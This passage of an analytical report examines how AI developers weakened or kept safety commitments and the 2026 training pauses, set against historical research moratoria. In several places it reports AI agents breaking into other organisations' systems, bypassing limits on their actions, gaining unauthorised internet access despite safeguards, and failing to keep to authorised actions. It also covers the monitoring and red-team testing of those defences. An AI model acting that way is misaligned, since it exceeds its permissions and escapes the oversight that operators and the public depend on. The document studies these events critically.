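| Exit clause | An extreme emergency | In the first case, Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Judge | Anthropic, which reports results to its board and the trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if the decision relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models |
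| Penalty | None stated | None stated |

Neither promise would oblige Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead and its competitors wouldn't all be safe. Yet this is very nearly the situation that Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy and considers likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic can also carry on when it is unsure about its competitors, because it has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. It also doesn't define a "significant lead", and American developers are usually so close together that the first promise may seldom apply.

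The second promise is a form of conditional restraint that would be useful in a stag hunt. But it requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or reckless company is enough to void it.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The statement expresses an attitude and doesn't specify what would trigger a pause, but it matches what Anthropic did in November, when it postponed a training run without any obvious obligation to.

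Other revisions loosened the policy. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to share unredacted risk reports on its models with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires sharing them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic also changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model used to cross it if it could significantly help a team with moderate resources, but now it must be able to replace one of the few experts who could do the work. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the real threat better, which is plausible, but the new threshold also looks harder to reach.

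The threshold for automated AI research could soon matter. Under version 3.4, one way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast, mostly thanks to AI, comes close to that, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold because the baselines differ. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline runs to October 2025. Even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it must delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors also holds.

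### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and argued for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards sooner, give governments tested rules to adopt, and bring people closer to agreement about the dangers. He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a main goal, and he doesn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy.

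He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If staff had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop development. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The credit rating agencies in the previous section faced a similar problem, since they lost business if they gave an honest but unwelcome grade.

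The higher levels would probably also have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection that quickly without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause. Staff had worked hard towards level 3 because it seemed achievable, but the next level seemed too remote to motivate them.

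He also describes a "grey zone", where a company can't show convincingly that a risk is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of its model helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after much research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone might be unable to convince others of the danger, and he fears people would see the pause as a false alarm.

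Karnofsky says the race doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But the prisoner's dilemma predicts that behavior, so he may mean that these companies wouldn't want a slowdown even if everyone joined it. If so, a rival's promise to slow down if they did too wouldn't persuade them, and only a rule that applied to every company would hold them back.

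His argument about distorted judgment is the most persuasive, because he describes pressure that he felt himself and that doesn't flatter his employer. But it equally supports keeping the pause and letting someone outside Anthropic decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise treats the bad incentives and the fear of falling behind as separate justifications.

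### Was it ever a commitment?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi criticises Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Readers of Karnofsky's post were the sharpest critics. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause.

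Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also pointed out that his own writing had always allowed for companies to stop keeping their commitments. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he had suggested that a company might do so if a developer without similar commitments was close to building more capable models.

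That is a better defense of Karnofsky than of Anthropic. The exit in the 2023 policy was much narrower than the one he suggested, and Anthropic had called its level 3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". Readers at the time had good reason to think that the existence of an ordinary careless competitor wouldn't release the company from its promise. They could also see that the board could change the policy. So Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the promise, but it gave up the part people had cared about most.

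Publishing a promise makes any change to it visible, and Anthropic had to explain its change in public. One commenter therefore went a little too far in arguing that a promise the company can change at any time commits it to nothing. The commenter's reasoning was that a pause really depends on whether the company's leaders think it is a good idea. But an unlimited power to amend a promise does let the company abandon it for any reason. Anthropic has the same power over version 3.0, so the new promises deserve the same skepticism.

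Another commenter noted that a code of practice under EU law and new laws in California and New York require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. Such laws supply the missing penalty, but punishing a company for breaking its own policy makes it legally safer for the company to promise less. A developer that promises only to publish a report can't be punished for failing to pause. The law avoids this problem only if it also sets a minimum for what the policy must contain.

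Critics also pointed to Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, so his family stands to gain a great deal if the company succeeds. This is a reason to give less weight to his assurance that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, since readers can't verify it. It doesn't refute his arguments, which can be checked against the texts.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

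In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

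OpenAI's trigger is clearer than Anthropic's because a rival's release is a public event. OpenAI's commitment is also stronger by default, since its requirements apply unless it invokes the exit clause, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if certain facts about its competitors are true. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether to invoke the clause, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee, and the policy sets no penalty.

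A reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI protects the public very little by refusing dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. The argument is weaker for dangers that grow with each additional model, such as an AI system acting against its developer's instructions, because a second unsafe model adds another chance of an accident.

The clause could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in turn. Suppose three companies rate their safeguards at 80 out of 100, and a fourth releases a model with safeguards rated 40. Each of the three could drop to 45 and still be more protective than the fourth. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company could argue that its adjustment made little difference because the others had already lowered their safeguards. Anthropic tried to rule out this race to the bottom in its 2023 footnote.

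### Promises with numbers and dates

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The promise was unusually easy to check in principle because it had a number and a deadline. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team responsible for this research had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after its two leaders resigned.

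The 20% applied to computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if its capacity later grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't publish accounts that would have let outsiders track how it used that computing power. The promise specified a clear action, but nobody was assigned to judge whether OpenAI kept it, so the public depended on employees talking to a journalist to find out.

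In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and report what their systems could do. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 against a detailed rubric, using their public disclosures.

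OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The researchers could give credit only for public evidence, so a company with good security but no published description of it would also have scored zero. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can verify the promises than of whether the companies kept them.

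At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to set out what level of risk each company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It said a final version would follow within three months, but missed that date too and published one in August 2025. Google published its framework on time, but when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it called the release experimental and didn't publish the model's safety documentation until about three weeks later.

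Late documents are fairly minor breaches. The Seoul commitments also included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep its risks below the threshold. Anthropic signed them, and that promise is hard to reconcile with version 3.0, in which the company declines to follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally. The Seoul text made no exception for competition, but it also gave nobody the power to judge compliance or penalize breaches, so nobody could enforce the promise.

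### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, an attempt to supply the outside judgment that had been missing. An evaluator with an employee's access could see a test result before the company decided how to describe it. The labs have so far given less access than that, as thezvi complained, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings that autumn meant the company still controlled what the public learned. An evaluator that depends on being invited back may also hesitate to criticise, even if, like METR, it takes no payment.

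Anthropic's policy has a separate, more detailed system of outside review. A reviewer receives the company's risk report, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it, and has 30 days to comment publicly. The reviewer can't reveal confidential information but may say whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. Organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic can't take part, nor can individual reviewers with close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also says it shouldn't choose teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their income, which seems to allow some payment from those companies.

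The review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers assess a report that Anthropic has written, whereas an embedded evaluator could look for problems the report leaves out. Neither can stop a training run. They can make a broken promise more embarrassing, but that helps only if the company minds the embarrassment more than the delay.

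### Money, politics or better judgment

Companies might weaken their promises because keeping them costs too much, because governments have lost interest in safety, or because the companies now understand the risks better. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What Anthropic's revisions show |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Costly promises go and cheap ones stay, especially when a trigger is near | The unconditional pause and the financial plan for it went; reports and published goals came in |
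| Political pressure | Promises weaken when regulation looks unlikely and recover when it looks likely | Karnofsky says political will fell short of his hopes, but that this was old news by 2026 |
| Better understanding of risk | Promises change in both directions, and new evidence about danger explains each change | Some thresholds changed for stated technical reasons, but the pause went without a claim that AI had become less dangerous |

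The timing is partly consistent with commercial pressure. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks but wouldn't automatically have triggered a pause.

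Anthropic's own statements also point to competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His remark could mean that pausing would cost Anthropic too much money, or that it wouldn't make the world safer.

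One way to tell whether a developer weakened its safety commitments for money or out of concern about careless rivals is to look at precautions that cost money without letting such a rival take the lead. For example, filters that block dangerous requests can lose a company customers, but they don't slow its research. Concern about careless rivals is therefore no reason to drop them, and if a developer weakened them too, money would be the better explanation. It would also suggest a financial motive if competitors demonstrably slowed down and the developer still found reasons not to.

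The political explanation will be easier to test if a law ever binds all the American developers. A company that dropped its promise only for lack of regulation should then not object to a strict limit on itself. As for better understanding, Karnofsky mainly came to think that writing a good promise years in advance was harder than he had expected, which could be true however dangerous AI turns out to be.

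### Promises that held

The main argument for flexible commitments is that a young field can't predict which tests will work or which safeguards will matter. If a company makes a rigid promise too early, its staff can get stuck on the wrong task or be tempted to satisfy the promise's wording while ignoring its purpose. In 2024, Karnofsky proposed that companies start with rough promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have protection Y in place", and that governments turn the ones that worked into rules.

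Anthropic's level 3 safeguards are the best example of such a promise working. The company turned them on when it could no longer rule out that a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons, although it hadn't shown that the danger was real. Classifiers had to screen conversations wherever the company or its partners sold the model. They sometimes blocked legitimate requests, and teams across the company had to handle complaints and exemptions. Karnofsky wanted the old policy replaced, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this protection without something like that policy, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.

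Anthropic narrowed the security half of the same promise in the month that it activated level 3. It no longer had to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to its systems. It argued that the dangers at this level didn't depend much on the few people able to steal a model. Karnofsky adds that protection against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

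Anthropic kept a smaller promise in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had said it would publish such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Writing a report costs far less than delaying a model. The classifiers cost more, but Anthropic could keep training and selling models while it used them. Karnofsky expected the promise to stop training to require a long pause at certain capability levels, and Anthropic rewrote that promise before its models reached them.

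## What AI developers have held back, and for how long

AI companies have slowed down several times when no written promise obliged them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but released only a version less than a tenth of the full model's size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

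By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, withholding it protected very little. Two students at Brown University had published their own copy in August 2019, using about $50,000 worth of computing to train it. OpenAI said at the release that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It may have exaggerated the danger, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a developer calls a model dangerous.

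### Chatbots that stayed inside

Google presented LaMDA, a capable chatbot, in May 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. The public couldn't use it, and from August 2022 Google let only small groups try it in a restricted app. Google worried that LaMDA would say false or offensive things, and in December 2022 executives told staff that such mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from its search advertising.

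Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, and Google released Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, a week later. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google had launched Bard over the objections of staff who thought it could cause harm.

Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had begun offering Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By that reasoning, a developer has little reason to keep holding back a model once a rival releases a similar one, so the least patient competitor determines how long the delay lasts. If an earlier release of Claude would have set off the same boom as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint postponed that boom by about half a year, and OpenAI got the customers.

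### Four months of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said that a new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic still sold its Opus models in those months, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. Revenue might have grown faster if Mythos had been on general sale.

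The estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, and it isn't clear which way his interests would have biased it. A large sacrifice looks good to people who worry about safety, but it isn't what investors most want to hear a few weeks before a stock market listing.

Holding back a model protects the public only if the company controls who can use it. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

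### OpenAI stops training twice

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems or bypassed limits on their actions, and pauses in training followed.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited form of this access, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports two further measures. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It was worried about the July incident and also that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability.

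Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September. The pause may have delayed Astra's release, but OpenAI listed only research work as stopped.

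OpenAI will still need extra computing power for monitoring after the pause ends. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

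OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet despite the August safeguards. This pause covered training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences, and they found previously unknown weaknesses through which agents could have reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October.

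The September pause led to repairs. But OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself, and during it anyone relying on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still holding back.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said on 22 October that their pilot review of some of OpenAI's defences earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

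OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. By early December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 instead. Customers waited roughly two months if GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of Astra, but if it is a separate model, OpenAI dropped Astra altogether.

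### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic disclosed its pause of higher-risk reinforcement learning environments at the end of August, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Fortune described the two rivals as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. Both companies had just discovered similar problems with their own agents, which is enough to explain why both paused. The pauses therefore don't show that one company's restraint led the other to hold back, as in a stag hunt, though that would be encouraging.

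The November delay was different because Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could provide at the time. The delay is "at least" six weeks, and Johnson reports that Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

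Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* gives the fullest account of what Anthropic is doing with the time:

- It has set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and replaced some outside software with its own.
- It is reviewing the training data to improve the next model's alignment.
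- Before it decided to move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, it had already moved dozens from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run its models.

Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has separately held back some frontier models from general release, but it still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, updates to its top models, on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions those updates and quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly".

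### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to using a new frontier model for capability research. Staff can use the model for alignment, security and other safety work as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use. The company hopes to learn something about the model before using it to help build its successor.

Three of the models that METR connected with Anthropic's speed-up finished training between July and October, or about one every 40 days. If each had counted as advancing the frontier, a two-week wait would have kept the newest model out of capability research about a third of the time. Researchers could still have used the previous model, so they would have lost only the newer model's improvement over it.

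The exemption for safety work is the weak point because Anthropic decides which research qualifies, and some research, such as finding better ways to train a model to follow instructions, can make a model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. A company could fix both problems fairly easily by logging every use of a model and letting an evaluator read the log. Amodei acknowledges that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

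### What Google did in the same weeks

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and restricted access to it at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). A restricted launch can be a safety measure or a way to ration scarce chips. Google's launch was a slowdown only if the company could have opened the model to more people sooner.

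Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker mocks Amodei's plan and has no special knowledge of Google, but the release dates are public. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow.

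Anthropic wasn't much more patient when OpenAI was the one holding back. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause.

These launches don't prove that either company took advantage of a rival's restraint. Companies plan launches well in advance, and OpenAI disclosed its pause only around 25 September, after Opus 5.5 was out. Google could not have learned of Anthropic's training delay from a public document before 26 October. A better test would be whether Google delays its own next large training run now that it knows about Anthropic's delay, but outsiders can't see that either.

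### The record in one place

| What was held back | How long | Stated reason | What went on meanwhile | What rivals did | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full GPT-2, 2019 | 9 months | Misuse, such as fake news | Release of smaller versions | Two students published a copy | Anyone could see the releases |
| Google: LaMDA, 2021–2023 | 22 months from presentation to Bard | False or offensive answers | Internal work, small trials | OpenAI released ChatGPT | The public saw only the launch |
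| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022–2023 | About a year | Not adding to the race | Safety research | OpenAI released ChatGPT | The public saw only the launch |
| Anthropic: Mythos, 2026 | February to June | Too dangerous for the public | Sales of Opus models | Closed much of the gap, by Amodei's estimate | Outsiders could see that it wasn't on general sale |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | An incident and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller runs and evaluations | Anthropic paused some training too | OpenAI only |
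| Anthropic: riskier training environments, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Agents acting against instructions | Other training | OpenAI paused too | Anthropic only |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of top models | 20 September to 1 October | A model's unauthorised internet access | Security testing and repairs | Anthropic released Opus 5.5; Google announced Argon | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Sales of other models | Google released four Gemini 4 models | Outsiders could see that the rollout had stopped |
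| Google: wider access to Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September | Not established | Other Gemini 4 releases | OpenAI was pausing training | Outsiders could see who had access |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run | At least six weeks, November to January | Security and alignment | Smaller research, model updates | Google released Gemini 4 Neon | Anthropic; the prospectus gives partial support |
| Anthropic: general release of some new models | No end date | Better detection of misuse | Internal use | OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 | Outsiders can't see which models are waiting |
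| Anthropic: new models' use in capability research | 14 days per model | Limiting recursive self-improvement | Safety work with the new model | OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence | Anthropic, unless evaluators see the logs |

### Would it have happened anyway?

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead to keep to its mission. Tech Trenches thinks the delay affected a training run nobody can see, while the products that bring in money arrived on schedule. The blogger Zvi (called "thezvi" in earlier sections) says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

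The best evidence on the November delay is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the same delay to the public as a safety measure.

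This helps Anthropic more than it hurts it. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic also wrote down the delay and a security reason before November began, so it can't have missed a start date that month and then invented a safety reason. And it made the decision before the listing, when telling investors about slower progress could have lowered the share price.

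Tech Trenches also says that each of Anthropic's warnings came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Coincidence would explain much of this. Between 12 September and 30 November, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, published its prospectus, updated Fable and Mythos, and listed its shares. About four in five days in that period were within ten days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random date would probably have looked well timed too.

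Part of the six weeks may have been a gap that Anthropic would have had even without any safety concern. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. The three models finished between July and October make this plausible, because a developer with several new models to study and prepare for sale has less need to start another at once.

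Another commenter replied that an insider would expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. This is a reasonable argument against a completely fake pause, since the staff who moved to new jobs would notice if the training run began on time. It works less well against an inflated baseline, because plans for large projects often slip and few employees would resign or go to a journalist over an optimistic November date.

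The complaint that products stayed on schedule gives little reason to doubt the pretraining delay, because this autumn's products would have arrived on time either way. It is a stronger criticism of the release hold, because a company that can still sell updates to its best models gives up less by holding others back.

An embedded evaluator could answer the most important question by confirming the day training starts. Zvi reports that the labs find full access expensive and awkward because they have intellectual property to hide. But a start date reveals much less than a training method, so a lab could allow that check even if it refused most others.

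### What set off the pauses, and what limited them

In 2026, the three training pauses in summer and early autumn followed incidents, while release holds mostly followed tests or a judgment about what a model could do. Companies examine a finished model before selling it, which gives them a natural point to stop. Training has no such point unless the company creates one. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining was the only training pause that did not follow an incident. It would be a more useful precedent than its length suggests if other developers also began to ask whether they were ready before each large run.

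The pauses have also been short. The longest completed hold in 2026 lasted about four months, and the dated training pauses at OpenAI add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. OpenAI ended each training pause when it judged its safeguards ready, and the September incident suggests that its August judgment was premature.

The other limit on how long a developer will wait is its lead over rivals. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which a developer thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Such a developer will wait while it stays ahead, because waiting can raise the 80%. Once a rival is about to pass it, waiting longer could reduce the chance to 60%, so it stops waiting. Every developer can reason this way, though they can't all be right that they are the safest. None of the completed holds in 2026 lasted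 longer than the few months that usually separate American developers.

The companies say that their restraint set them back, but they have published very little that would show by how much. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. They added that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged such costs. The only specific figure either has attached to these measures is OpenAI's 20% for monitoring, a safeguard that lets training continue.

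Nearly all that developers have given up so far is research time and potential sales of new models. No developer in this record withdrew a model that customers were already paying for. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which probably overlapped with the pause of riskier training, but found that the company was speeding up.

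## When scientists and other companies stopped for safety reasons

Flu researchers stopped one kind of experiment for just over a year, and the US government later refused to fund similar work for three years. Both halts lasted far longer than any that an AI developer completed in 2026. However, a halt on editing human embryos failed because of a single scientist.

### From one laboratory to federal rules

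The best-known halt was in research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the halt to the work of Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In late 1970 she began preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

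Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz dropped the experiment anyway, and that winter Berg suspended the whole line of work. By June 1972 Mertz had found a very easy way to join DNA and had made the hybrid molecules. Putting them into bacteria might have made her the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed the molecules.

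Berg's laboratory lost its lead because of this restraint. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used her method on DNA that didn't come from viruses, and they cloned bacterial genes in March 1973. By October they had put frog DNA into bacteria with the help of Berg's student John Morrow. Berg learned of it only afterwards and was upset. Cohen and Boyer had taken some care themselves by avoiding tumour viruses, but they got the credit and later the patents.

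In January 1973, at a first meeting on the risks, Francis Black of Yale objected that precautions would slow down cancer research. He said the lives the research would save might justify even five or ten deaths. Anyone who proposes a slowdown has to answer some version of this argument, because delay also harms people if the technology works.

In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The letter advised caution with other animal DNA but didn't ask for a halt. Cohen and Boyer also signed it. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

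About 140 people then met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium, which had lasted seven months, with graded precautions, but kept a ban on a few experiments. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The organisers had left human genetic engineering and weapons off the agenda, which probably made agreement easier, though critics complained that this excluded the public's wider concerns.

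The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in mid-1976. In Europe, the molecular biology organisation EMBO had an advisory committee on the subject from 1975 to 1980, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, partly because new findings suggested that bacteria couldn't readily use natural genes from higher organisms. Unlike most of the changes to AI companies' promises, the NIH's change followed evidence that the danger was smaller than feared.

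### Patents and the race for insulin

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium that both men had signed. Yi reports that Berg worried publicity about the patent would derail the safety talks, and few people at Asilomar knew about it. Cohen later defended the patent by saying that Stanford's licences would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines.

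The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding. In April 1976, Boyer co-founded a private company, Genentech, which joined a race to make human insulin in bacteria. Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Genentech avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the rules for natural DNA didn't cover. It made insulin this way in 1978 and signed a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly.

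This was arguably a loophole, but an artificial gene was also less likely to carry the hidden viral DNA that the rules were meant to guard against. Although the rules didn't bind Genentech, it had practical reasons to care about them. It had used its early investment to pay for insulin work in Boyer's university laboratory, where the rules did apply, and Congress was considering laws that would have covered companies too. In 1980 the NIH added a procedure for companies to comply voluntarily.

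The best-known breach happened at a university that had to follow the rules. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, cloned rat insulin DNA using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that the young scientists racing to clone insulin seemed to think it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

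### Two pauses on dangerous viruses

By late 2011, laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments while scientists and governments discussed the risks. They ended the halt on 23 January 2013, after 369 days. Researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer for new US rules.

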